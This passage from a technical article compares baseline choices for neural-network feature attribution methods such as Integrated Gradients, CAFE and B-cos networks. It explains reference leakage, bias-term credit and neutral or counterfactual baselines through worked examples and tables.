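The largest drop, for ResNet-50, is 1.44 percentage points, but this raises the error rate by about a fifth, from 7.44 to 8.88 per cent. Hesse and colleagues also trained small networks to predict ten-year survival from 118 medical attributes. Removing the bias terms had almost no effect on average across 200 training sets, even though each had only 100 examples. They suspect that networks learn to compensate for the missing terms by averaging within layers. They don't expect the result to hold for every network, and advise developers to test their own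 model first.

### B-cos networks

Most of the recent bias-free models belong to a family that began with *B-cos Networks* (2022). A B-cos neuron has no bias term. It scales its weight vector w to length 1, written ŵ, and computes

$$\hat{w}^\top x \times |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1}$$

The cosine measures how closely the input's direction matches that of the weights. With B above 1, usually 2, the neuron responds strongly only when they are well aligned, which pushes training towards weights that resemble meaningful patterns in the input. The output's magnitude never exceeds the length of the input vector, so a zero input gives 0 and the proof above applies.

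Networks in this family leave out bias terms to achieve completeness. On any input, a ReLU network acts like a linear function W(x)x + b(x), where b(x) collects the effects of the bias terms. An explanation based on W(x) alone omits b(x). Without bias terms, W(x)x is the whole output, and each feature's share of it can serve as its score.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, tested the effect of the bias terms separately. They converted a pretrained ResNet-18 into a B-cos network and trained it further, once with bias terms and once without. ImageNet accuracy was 71.2 per cent with bias terms and 71.5 per cent without. Removing them raised the localisation score, which measures how well an explanation picks out the right picture in a grid of several, from 47.2 to 87.6. However, Arya and colleagues warn that bias-free networks without the B-cos change can lose a lot of performance.

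Across the 12 converted image classifiers, the B-cos version was more accurate than the original in five cases, equal in one and less accurate in six. The largest drop was from 80.9 to 77.3 per cent, for a ResNet-50 with newer pretrained weights. The conversion changes both the bias terms and B, so these comparisons don't show how much of a loss comes from the missing bias terms.

The same uncertainty applies to later work. In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted language models and also removed the bias terms in attention and layer normalisation. The accuracy of one model, BERT, fell by about 1 per cent on news topics and hate speech and by 4.21 per cent on film reviews. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) extends the design to image generators. In *B-cos GNNs*, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (May 2026) applied it to graph neural networks, which work on data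 such as molecules. The networks' F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.72 and from 0.79 to 0.73 on two chemical datasets, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on images of digits. Groß and colleagues consider the design suitable for classification and leave regression on graphs to future work.

The original B-cos image networks represent each pixel by its red, green and blue values and by 1 minus each of these. A black pixel is then (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), so it isn't zero and can receive a score. No possible image is encoded as all zeros. Because a colour value and its complement always add up to 1, a layer can also recover something close to a bias term from the input.

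Even with no bias terms and no leakage, two methods can divide the same output differently. For example, suppose a B-cos neuron with B = 2 and weights (1, 0) receives the input (3, 4). The cosine between the input and the weights is 3/5 = 0.6, so the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The B-cos explanation treats 0.6 as a fixed factor and gives scores of 1.8 and 0. The neuron is also homogeneous, because scaling an input doesn't change its direction, so the formula from Hesse and colleagues gives the Integrated Gradients scores from zero, which are about 2.95 and -1.15. Both pairs add up to 1.8, but only the second reflects that x₂ lowers the output. Although x₂ has a weight of 0, it turns the input away from the weight vector, and without it the output would be 3. The B-cos explanation leaves out this effect, much as CAFE leaves out the features' influence on attention weights when it holds those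 weights constant.

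## What a zero baseline hides instead

If the network's nonlinear functions map 0 to 0, a zero baseline hides nothing through leakage, but it can still mislead a reader about what the network relies on. A feature may score zero only because its value is 0, and whoever prepared the data chose which original value to represent as 0. The network may also behave strangely on an all-zero input because it wasn't trained on one. Finally, a method that compares the network with its bias-free copy credits part of the output to the bias terms instead of the features.

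### Features whose value is zero

Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature at its baseline value, so with a baseline of zeros, features whose value is 0 always score zero, even if the model relies on them. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a photograph of a killer whale, where Integrated Gradients does not highlight the whale's black parts. Likewise, if a patient's blood sugar level were 0, a good model would predict high risk because of it, but blood sugar would score zero.

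*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* proves that this happens in every method that multiplies xᵢ - rᵢ by another quantity. Integrated Gradients has this form, and a separate theorem covers Shapley values with a single baseline. CAFE also satisfies missingness, so it has the same limitation.

A zero baseline can hide the influence of both features in the XNOR network from the previous section, 1 - ReLU(x₁ - x₂) - ReLU(x₂ - x₁). At (0, 0) the output is 1. Both features are at their baseline value and score 0, so CAFE credits the whole output to the bias term of 1 in the output layer, even though changing either feature to 1 would lower the output to 0. Coding the two values as -1 and 1, so that neither is 0, doesn't help. The output at the zero baseline is still 1, and both features still score 0 at (-1, -1).

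Black pixels can matter just as much in images of digits. A handwritten 1 is a 1 partly because the area to its left is black; a few white pixels there could turn it into a 4 or a 7. *Evaluations and Methods* proposes a method that looks for pixels where small changes most easily alter the prediction. This method marks such black areas as well as the white strokes, while Integrated Gradients and other existing methods mainly marked the strokes.

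The insertion test, a common way to grade attribution methods, can hide the problem. It keeps the pixels that a method ranks highest, sets the others to a fixed replacement value and records the network's output, so a pixel that already has that value can't affect the result. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline came first among nine rankings when the replacement value was 0. When the replacement value was 1 (white), it came fifth, behind the plain gradient, which uses no baseline. On ImageNet, it fell only from first to third.

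*Visualizing the Impact* replies that this blindness is part of what a baseline means. It argues that nobody wants a method to highlight missing features, and that a baseline of any other constant colour would be just as blind to pixels of that colour. This is convincing when 0 means that something is absent and the reader only wants to know what the present features did. It is less convincing when the absence is itself evidence, as when a doctor doubts an infection because the patient has no fever. Exact zeros are also very common in real data, and few features match any other fixed value so often. Zeros fill most of a digit image and all but one entry of a one-hot vector.

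### Zero depends on how the inputs are coded

A temperature of 0 is the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale, but on the Fahrenheit scale it is about -18 °C. A row of zeros can therefore stand for different inputs depending on the units. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, built an experiment on this fact. They add the same list of numbers, m, to every input, and subtract w·m from the bias term of each first-layer neuron with weights w:

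$$w\cdot(x + m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every first-layer neuron has the same pre-activation as before, so the rest of the network computes the same values. The predictions, gradients and weights don't change. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the explanation shouldn't change either, a requirement they call input invariance.

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, with pixels coded from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For a second network, they subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that black became -1 and white became 0, and kept the same weights but adjusted the biases. Both networks classified 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. They then compared the two networks' scores for the same digits, and repeated the comparison with a shift in the pattern of a checkered box.

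| Method | Scores after subtracting 1 from every pixel | Scores after the checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Value times gradient | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | Changed | Changed |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | Same | Changed |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Changed | Changed |
| PatternAttribution | Same | Same |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network layer by layer and implicitly uses zero as its baseline. PatternAttribution derives its reference point from how the data vary, so a constant shift in the inputs does not affect its scores.

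In the second coding, a row of zeros is an all-white image, so the white strokes of a digit score zero and the black background can receive credit. The black baseline gives the same scores in both codings because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which moved from 0 to -1 along with the images. This doesn't work for a checkered shift, because a uniform baseline can't change by different amounts at different pixels.

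They also showed that someone could use a shift to plant a chosen explanation. The gradient stays the same, so anyone can solve for the shift that makes value times gradient equal a picture of their choice. They chose a hand-drawn cat and limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit remained visible. The cat appeared in the scores of every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

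Preventing leakage doesn't prevent this problem. Suppose we recode the input to the one-neuron network 1 - ReLU(1 - x) as u = x - 2. The hidden neuron's bias term changes from 1 to -1, and the network becomes 1 - ReLU(-1 - u). The input x = 2 is now u = 0. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives this input a score of 1 in the old coding and 0 in the new one, although neither baseline leaks.

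*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that the comparison is unfair because the black baseline shifts with the data while the zero baseline stays fixed. In the paper's experiment, shifting the zero baseline by the same amount as the images left the scores unchanged, for both a uniform and a cross-shaped shift. This follows from the formula for Integrated Gradients, which depends on the difference x - r and on the gradients between x and r. Neither changes if both points move together.

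The general property, affine scale invariance, predates the dispute. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proved it for a family of path methods that includes the straight-line one. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes it as the idea that a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution. In an example from *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), a developer converts a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the scores stay the same if the input and the baseline still represent the same temperatures.

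So the fault lies in the rule "always use zeros", not in Integrated Gradients. But accepting this reply weakens the case for zero. In the new coding, the shifted baseline m generally leaks, yet it gives the same scores as the leak-free zeros did in the old coding. A developer who chooses zero therefore has to explain why 0 means "none" in the network's input coding.

Ordinary preprocessing also moves the zero point, and it is a more likely case in practice than the hand-drawn cats. If a developer standardises the features by subtracting each one's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the zero and mean baselines become the same vector, so the choice between them that Dejl and colleagues discuss disappears.

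Image networks have this ambiguity too. The ImageNet network in *Evaluations and Methods* subtracts 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 from the red, green and blue values and divides the results by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Afterwards, a vector of zeros is a brownish grey image, and a black pixel is about (-2.12, -2.04, -1.80). The paper also reports that on images with black backgrounds, LRP could give credit to the background when researchers standardised the pixels, but not when they coded them from 0 to 1.

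### Inputs unlike the training data

The path from a zero baseline passes through blends of the baseline and the input, such as a photograph at a tenth of its brightness. *Visualizing the Impact* points out that these blends generally don't resemble the training data. They would only if the data were convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two plausible examples was also plausible. In the article's Inception V4 example, the large gradients occur near the baseline, so nearly black images strongly influence the scores.

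A function from Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, shows how this can change a ranking. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. At the inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (4, 4) the second formula applies, so x₁ has three times the slope of x₂. From a zero baseline, however, the path also crosses the region where the first formula applies:

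| Input | Share of the path in the lower region | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2/3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (4, 4) | 1/4 | 10 | 6 |

If all the training examples had values above 1, the data would not have determined the lower formula. But which feature looks more important at (1.5, 1.5) would still depend on that formula.

*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports a severe case in large language models. On a path from all-zero embeddings to those of a real text, the early points lie far outside anything the model normally processes, and the gradients there are so large that they dominate the scores. The paper concludes that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for these models. Layer normalisation probably contributes to the large gradients. It divides its input by the input's spread, so shrinking the input to a hundredth of its size makes the gradient through that layer about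 100 times as large.

Blanking out part of an image can also mislead a network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part anywhere in an image made convolutional networks predict the wrong class. They appeared to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of the rest of the image. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking unimportant regions of medical images shifted predictions towards "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Blank pixels coded as 0 add no activity to the bias-free copy, but the blank shape may still affect the original network's prediction.

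Results on medical data from Geiger and colleagues also favour baselines close to real data. Their ideal baseline is a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the patient's data only where there is disease. By missingness, everything else scores zero, so the property that hides black pixels under a zero baseline is useful here because it removes irrelevant ones. The scores got gradually worse as the baseline moved from this ideal, through computer-generated approximations, to zeros. But the study judged the scores by comparing them with those from the perfect counterfactual, so the result mainly matters to readers who want to know how a patient differs from a healthy version of themselves.

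Other baselines may not avoid the problem. Higgs and colleagues warn that the average state of a physical system may never occur, particularly when it has many variables. Even a path between two realistic states can cross regions with no physical meaning.

A better defence of the zero baseline applies to homogeneous networks, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. The gradient of such a network is the same all the way from zero to the input, so the unrealistic points on the path contribute the same gradient as the real input. Most networks have bias terms, so this defence doesn't apply to them.

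### Credit that goes to the bias terms

Integrated Gradients leaves f(0) out of its scores when the baseline is zero, but CAFE has to account for all of f(x), because its bias-free copy of the network outputs 0 at that baseline. CAFE gives the bias terms one score for their positive effects and one for their negative ones, each summed over all layers. Dejl and colleagues suggest that these scores can reveal predictions that depend more on the bias terms than on the input.

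A large bias score is easy to misread, however. In the earlier linear model M, subtracting 3 and 2 from the features raised the bias term from 1 to 13, out of an output of 15 at (4, 2). The model still uses the features exactly as it did before. If 3 and 2 are the training means, 13 is the prediction for an average input, and the large bias score only means that the prediction at (4, 2) is close to it.

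In a nonlinear network, the effect of a bias term also depends on the input. Srinivas and Fleuret show this with an exact decomposition of a ReLU network's output:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

The first sum adds up each feature's value times its gradient, and the second does the same for every bias term. To prove the formula, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias term as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The network then has no bias terms and is homogeneous, so its output is the sum of value times gradient over all inputs, including the extra ones. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) checked the formula numerically and found an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, the size of a rounding error.

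For f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x), the decomposition gives the following credits:

| Input | Output | Feature x | Hidden neuron's bias term | Output layer's bias term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| x = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bias terms are the same in both rows, but their total credit rises from 0 to 1 because raising x switches the hidden neuron off and removes its negative contribution. Part of the credit at x = 2 therefore reflects the effect of x, although x scores 0. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives x the whole output of 1.

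Srinivas and Fleuret prefer their decomposition because it needs no baseline. CAFE with a zero baseline can credit the output to either the bias terms or x, depending on a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how far the scores include effects that cancel each other out. At x = 2, a setting of 0 gives the entire output to the bias terms, and a setting of 1 gives x a score of 1 and the bias terms a combined score of 0. At 0.5, the default that Dejl and colleagues recommend, x and the bias terms get half each. A bias score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the setting. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge that CAFE can overestimate effects. The network ReLU(-ReLU(1 - x)) always outputs 0, but at x = 1 and a setting of 1, CAFE gives x a score of 1 and the bias terms -1.

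The hidden amounts can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks the constants from batch normalisation are often much larger than the ordinary bias terms. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that bias terms contribute substantially to the output when gradients are close to zero.

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, so D feature scores can't in general describe all of them. This is one argument for separate bias scores. In an image network, bias scores can also show roughly where the bias credit belongs. A convolutional layer applies the same bias term at every position, but the effect at each position depends on the nearby pixels, so the credits form a map. Srinivas and Fleuret's FullGrad method adds these maps to the map of value times gradient. To produce a clear picture, it takes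 absolute values, rescales the maps and leaves out the bias terms of fully connected layers, so the result no longer adds up to the output.

Another option is to pass the bias credit on to the features. Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, start at the output layer and divide each layer's bias among the nodes that feed into it, adding the result to the bias of the layer below. Every feature ends up with a share of the constant in the local linear model, so a feature whose value is 0 can receive credit. In the XNOR network at (0, 0), an even split would give each feature half of the output. But this score would come from the rule for dividing the bias, not from a comparison with another input, so a reader couldn't infer from it what would happen if the feature changed. Dejl and colleagues keep bias credit separate from feature credit, and note that passing biases back works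 only with piecewise linear functions such as ReLU.

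## Mean, averaged and prediction-neutral baselines

Most alternatives to a zero baseline are meant either to resemble real data or to produce an uninformative prediction. Neither property prevents leakage, because a realistic input gives the network many values to process, and neurons can be highly active even when the prediction is uninformative.

### Mean and median inputs

A developer builds a mean baseline by averaging each feature over the training data, and a median baseline by taking each feature's middle value. Both are easy to compute and give every continuous feature an ordinary value, but categorical features are harder to handle. Suppose a table of house sales has one column per neighbourhood, with a 1 for the house's own neighbourhood and a 0 in the others. The mean baseline is then a house partly in every neighbourhood, and the median baseline is a house in none of them unless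 more than half of the houses share one.

A mean baseline leaks like any other non-zero input. If the developer standardises the features first, the mean becomes zero and the baseline no longer leaks, but this only moves the missing credit into the bias terms.

The output at the mean input also usually differs from the mean output. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, illustrates this with the function

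$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$$

where both features follow a standard normal distribution. Both means are 0 and f(0, 0) = 1, but the average output is 2, because the spread of x₁ around its mean raises the average of the square. Scores from the mean input therefore explain why an output differs from 1, not why it differs from the average. In a network that Hentschel trained on house sales in Ames, Iowa, the gap was smaller. The average log price was 12.014 and the prediction at the mean input was 11.948, which corresponds to a price about 6 per cent lower.

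### Averaging over many baselines

Expected Gradients (Erion et al., 2021) runs Integrated Gradients from many baselines drawn from the training data and averages the scores. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou et al., 2021) gives the usual reason for averaging, that a single baseline is less likely to dominate the result. But the sampled baselines are real examples with non-zero values, so nearly all of them leak.

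In a linear model, averaging scores over many baselines gives the same result as using the mean input as the baseline. Each baseline r gives feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ - rᵢ), and the average of these scores is wᵢ(xᵢ - r̄ᵢ), where r̄ᵢ is the average baseline value. If the features of M(x) = 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 1 average 3 and 2, Expected Gradients gives the input (4, 2) scores of 2 and 0, the same as the single baseline (3, 2) did.

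If the baseline values average zero, the errors cancel in a linear model but generally not in a nonlinear one. For example, suppose a single neuron computes ReLU(x) at x = 4, and the two baselines are 3 and -3. The first gives x a score of 1 and the second a score of 4, so the average is 2.5, whereas a zero baseline gives 4. The difference of 1.5 is the neuron's average output at the two baselines, (3 + 0)/2, which isn't zero even though the baselines average zero. Averaging therefore spreads the leakage over many baselines but doesn't necessarily remove it.

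### Neutral outputs and active neurons

Other methods choose the baseline by the network's output. The idea extends the old advice to check that f(r) is close to zero, and it has the same weakness. Consider a simple loan model that adds income and subtracts debts, with no bias terms:

$$N(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

An applicant with an income of 6 and debts of 2 gets an output of 4. Two baselines with a neutral output of 0 explain it very differently:

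| Baseline | Hidden neurons | Output at baseline | Score of income | Score of debts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 6 | -2 |
| (5, 5) | 5 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

At (0, 0), none of the network's neurons is active. At (5, 5), both hidden neurons are active and their effects cancel in the output. The scores add up to 4 in both cases, but the debts count against the applicant in the first row and in her favour in the second, because her debts of 2 are below the baseline value of 5.

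Neutrality is a weak condition because it constrains only the output. For a network with one output and n features, f(r) = 0 is a single equation with n unknowns, so it usually has infinitely many solutions if it has any. Silence requires every neuron to be at zero, but even that doesn't rule out leakage. A neuron can be at zero because its incoming products cancel, as in the XNOR network.

Conversely, a baseline can be free of leakage without being neutral. In Hentschel's example, the term (x₁ - 1)² is a neuron with a bias of -1 and a squaring activation. The bias-free copy computes x₁² + x₂, so nothing in it is active at (0, 0). Yet the original function outputs 1 there, while its average output is 2.

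### Averaging over neutral examples

Hentschel's method, Canonical Integrated Gradients, aims to explain why the model predicts f(x) rather than a neutral value f₀. For regression, f₀ is the average outcome. For classification, it is the raw class scores that correspond to the overall class frequencies. Dejl and colleagues instead treat equal class probabilities as neutral. For a disease that affects one patient in 100, the neutral prediction is therefore 1 per cent under Hentschel's definition and 50 per cent under theirs.

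Because many inputs produce f₀, the method averages over them instead of choosing one:

1. Run the model on every training example and record how far its prediction is from f₀.
2. Give each example a weight that falls off with that distance along a bell curve. Hentschel sets the curve's width at a low quantile of the distances, such as the fifth percentile.
3. Adjust the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average prediction is exactly f₀.
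4. Run Integrated Gradients from these examples and take the weighted average of the scores.

By completeness, the scores then sum to exactly f(x) - f₀. At the input (3, 1), the function (x₁ - 1)² + x₂ outputs 5, and the three approaches divide that output as follows:

| Baseline | Average output at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean input | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| All examples (Expected Gradients) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
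| Neutral examples | 2 | 2.44 | 0.56 | 3 |

The last two rows have the same total but divide it differently. Examples with a neutral prediction have an average x₂ of 0.44 instead of 0, so an x₂ of 1 is less unusual among them. Hentschel considers the mean input's error more serious, because its scores explain a gap of the wrong size. But the mean input, which is (0, 0) in this example, is the only one of the three that doesn't leak.

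On real data, the approaches mostly agreed on which features matter overall. In the Ames network, the average size of each feature's scores had a correlation of 0.996 between Expected Gradients and Hentschel's method. However, switching from Hentschel's method to Expected Gradients or the mean input changed the most important feature for roughly 17 to 20 per cent of individual houses. Hentschel's method was faster than Expected Gradients, taking 1.5 seconds for 1,000 houses instead of 18.7, because it needed about 123 baselines rather than 1,000.

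Hentschel also trained a classifier on small images of handwritten digits and compared pixel importance across 540 test images. The new method's results had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the mean image and from Expected Gradients, but only 0.75 with those from a black image. Hentschel attributes the lower correlation to the black image being unlike the data and not neutral. But the black image also leaks in this network, unlike the mean image, because Hentschel standardised the pixels before training. The mean image therefore reaches the first layer as a vector of roughly zeros, while the black image has many non-zero entries.

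Hentschel's baselines are real houses and real digits, so the network still responds to them. In the loan model, every applicant whose income equals their debts has a neutral output of 0. If these applicants have positive incomes that average 5, the averaged scores for the applicant at (6, 2) are again 1 for income and 3 for debts. Although every baseline is neutral, on average they lower the income score by five and raise the debts score by five.

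### Training the network to be neutral at zero

In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) kept the zero baseline and changed how they trained the networks. Their networks predict whether a molecule binds to a protein, and the baseline is a molecule whose atom and atom-pair features are all zero. They found that the networks didn't give this molecule a neutral prediction without extra training, so they made each training batch of 99 examples from 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the zero molecule labeled 1, and 33 copies labeled 0.

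No prediction can fit both labels. If p is the predicted probability of binding, the average loss on the zero molecules is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - p)$$

which is smallest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the prediction to 0.5, midway between the predictions for binding and non-binding molecules. A molecule with a prediction of 0.97 then has scores that sum to 0.47 before any rescaling.

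If the network's nonlinear functions map 0 to 0, this baseline is neutral and doesn't leak. Bias terms can still activate neurons, but none of that activity comes from the baseline's values. The baseline doesn't leak because its values are zero, not because of the training. A developer could also train the network to make a neutral prediction at (3, 2), by giving that input both labels equally often, but that baseline would still leak. A classifier without bias terms would output 0.5 at zero with no extra training.

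The method takes up two thirds of every batch, and it can't help someone who has to explain a finished network. It also leaves the scores at zero for features whose value is zero.

McCloskey and colleagues tested their scores on 16 invented binding rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl group". The networks were almost perfectly accurate on new molecules, but for several rules the scores often failed to pick out the right atoms. For each of these rules, the researchers used the misplaced scores to find a small change to a molecule that made the network's prediction wrong. In one case the prediction fell from 0.97 to 0.20, although the altered molecule still satisfied the rule. This is good evidence that the scores reflected what the networks had learned. The study doesn't show how much the neutral baseline helped, because it didn't compare these networks with ones trained without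 the zero molecules.

### Baselines found by unlearning

Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *UNI*, object to every fixed baseline on the grounds that it adds an assumption of its own. A black image makes dark objects hard to credit, a blurred image does the same for smooth ones, and a noisy image produces speckled scores. They instead compute a separate baseline for each photograph:

1. Change the network's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on the photograph. The altered network has partly "unlearned" it.
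2. Change the photograph slightly until the original network's output on it resembles the altered network's output on the unchanged photograph. This takes ten steps, and the total change always has length 0.25.
3. Use the changed photograph as the baseline for Integrated Gradients.

Choi and colleagues want the network's confidence to rise steadily from baseline to photograph. The correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.97 for UNI and 0.69 for ordinary Integrated Gradients on ResNet-18, and 0.95 and 0.28 on EfficientNet. UNI's scores also changed less under an attack that altered the image without changing the predicted class. On a vision transformer, 40.7 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same, compared with 17.1 per cent for Integrated Gradients. The results for two of the other networks are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying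 error. In a test of whether scores match the effect of replacing pixels, UNI had the highest or joint-highest correlation for five of six networks, but the values were low, between 0.06 and 0.18.

The baseline that Choi and colleagues describe as featureless is almost identical to the photograph. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 0.25 alters a typical value by less than a thousandth of the range from black to white. The baseline still contains the object, and the network still processes nearly all of it. The 2017 warning about adversarial examples therefore applies directly.

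The linear model M shows what this does to the scores. The change of length 0.25 that lowers its output fastest is -0.25 × (2, 3)/√13, or about (-0.14, -0.21). With that baseline, the scores are

$$2 \times 0.139 \approx 0.28 \quad\text{and}\quad 3 \times 0.208 \approx 0.62$$

These scores are the same for every input because the distance to the baseline depends only on the weights. They sum to 0.90, while the output at (4, 2) is 15. Such scores can be useful for measuring how sensitive the output is to small changes, but they don't measure how much the features' actual values contribute.

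### References in the space of predictions

In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) define the reference as a prediction and use an algorithm to find an image that produces it. This prediction gives all classes equal probability, an idea they take from *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*.

The algorithm first computes a path from the network's current prediction to one that gives every class equal probability. The square roots of the class probabilities form a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1, and the path is the shortest arc between the points for these two predictions. The algorithm then changes the image in small steps so that the network's predictions roughly follow this arc, limiting the size of each step and penalising speckled changes. Finally, it adds up the gradients along the resulting series of images, as Integrated Gradients does along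 a straight line.

Martino and Tschiatschek tested six networks on 1,001 ImageNet photographs. FRInGe did best on a test that restores pixels to a blurred image and checks whether the sizes of the scores match the rise in confidence, beating ten existing methods on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for Integrated Gradients. When the test considered only the order of the pixels, a method based on blurring scored 0.563 against FRInGe's 0.492. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that a test based on blurring may favour that method. FRInGe is also slow, taking 55 seconds per image on ResNet-18 compared with 3 for Integrated Gradients.

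The final image often misses the neutral prediction. When Martino and Tschiatschek removed one of the limits on step size, the final images' predictions on ResNet-50 had an average Kullback-Leibler divergence of 2.435 from equal probabilities, the same as a prediction spread evenly over only about 88 of the 1,000 classes. The main experiments keep this limit, which tends to increase the divergence. Completeness holds for whichever image the algorithm reaches, but only approximately. With the limit in place, the sum of the scores was off by an average of 42 per cent on ResNet-50 and 1 per cent on ResNet-18.

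One of their control experiments illustrates how a network's output can be neutral while its hidden neurons are still active. They followed the same route of predictions for one photograph, but without penalizing speckle or adapting the steps to the network's geometry. The predictions became much less certain, while the images still looked almost the same as the original. The network was still receiving nearly all of the photograph's content, but the effects of that content on the classes had become more balanced. The full method makes smoother changes, but it does not require the hidden neurons to become inactive either.

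### Counterfactual scans

Geiger and colleagues use a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline, partly because a zero baseline can hide the disease. Manometry records pressure along the oesophagus, and some diseases show up as missing pressure, with values near zero.

Two kinds of model generate the healthy version. A variational autoencoder compresses the scan into a short list of numbers, adjusts them until the classifier's output moves towards "healthy", and turns them back into an image. A diffusion model adds noise to the scan, then removes it while steering towards healthy examples, without using the classifier. Both aim for a healthy scan, but the method's theory calls for a neutral prediction, which a healthy scan may not produce.

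The evaluation used scans with the diseased region already marked. The table gives the percentage of total attribution that fell outside that region, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Average healthy scan | 81 | 91 | 83 |
| 50 random training scans (Expected Gradients) | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| Healthy version from diffusion model | 75 | 85 | 60 |
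| Healthy version from autoencoder | 72 | 88 | 61 |

The counterfactual baselines did best on all three datasets. Averages of real scans did not reliably improve on a baseline of zeros, and on brain scans they were clearly worse. Subtracting the healthy version from the scan alone put 87 to 97 per cent of the attribution outside the region, so the network's gradients add useful information. Even with the best baselines, most of the attribution fell outside the region.

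These percentages measure agreement with the marked regions, not with the network. Geiger and colleagues found a sign of this difference when they kept only the scores inside the marked regions and replaced the highest-scoring pixels first. They expected the classifier's confidence to drop quickly, but it didn't on any of the datasets. They suggest that the classifier may use information outside the regions, or that the replaced pixels may confuse it.

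Leakage matters for the first possibility. A healthy version of a scan leaves most of the image in place, so the network is about as active as it is on the original. Suppose a classifier partly relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. If the generated version keeps the label, every pixel in the label scores zero, however strongly the label affects the prediction. This does not affect a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but a developer looking for this kind of shortcut could miss it.

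### The case for accepting some leakage

Supporters of these baselines can accept all this and still prefer them. Hentschel mainly argues that the question should determine the baseline. If a parent asks why a model predicts an unusual adult height for a newborn girl, the natural comparison is with other girls. On this contrastive reading, the fact that those girls' data activate the network is no objection, because the leakage is part of the answer.

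This argument is strong for baselines that represent a definite group or alternative, such as girls or a healthy version of the same patient, but weaker for baselines defined only by a neutral output. In the loan model, the question "Why 4 rather than 0?" has two correct answers, with opposite signs for the debts. Hentschel's method produces one answer by averaging over typical neutral examples, but the reader has to know what those examples are like. When an auditor needs a single baseline to inspect, Hentschel suggests the neutral input closest to the average of the data, but concedes that there may be no real examples near it.

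The other argument is realism, since a row of zeros can force the network to extrapolate. But the path between two real examples can still be unrealistic. Geiger and colleagues point out that another patient's scan has different anatomy, so the images halfway between the two scans can be implausible. Their counterfactuals reduce this problem by staying close to the patient's own scan, but this closeness also leaves much of the scan's effect on the network uncredited.

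## Which attribution methods are affected

Reference leakage can occur in any method that lets the user choose a non-zero baseline. How much it changes the scores depends on how the baseline enters the network. Integrated Gradients and its relatives run the whole network on the baseline. Gradient times input and basic layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) don't run the network on a baseline, but their formulas implicitly use a baseline of zeros. CAFE runs the bias-free copy of the network on the baseline. Replacement methods overwrite part of the input, or part of the network's internal activity, and leave the rest in place.

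| How the baseline enters | Methods | Can its values leak? | Where hidden neurons start if the baseline is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full network runs on it | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, SHAP with a fixed baseline | Yes | Wherever the bias terms put them |
| The formula assumes zeros | Gradient times input, basic LRP | No, the user can't change it | At zero |
| The bias-free copy runs on it | CAFE | Yes | At zero |
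| It overwrites part of the input or network | Occlusion, LIME, ablation | Yes | Wherever the bias terms and the remaining values put them |

The entries "at zero" assume nonlinear functions that map 0 to 0.

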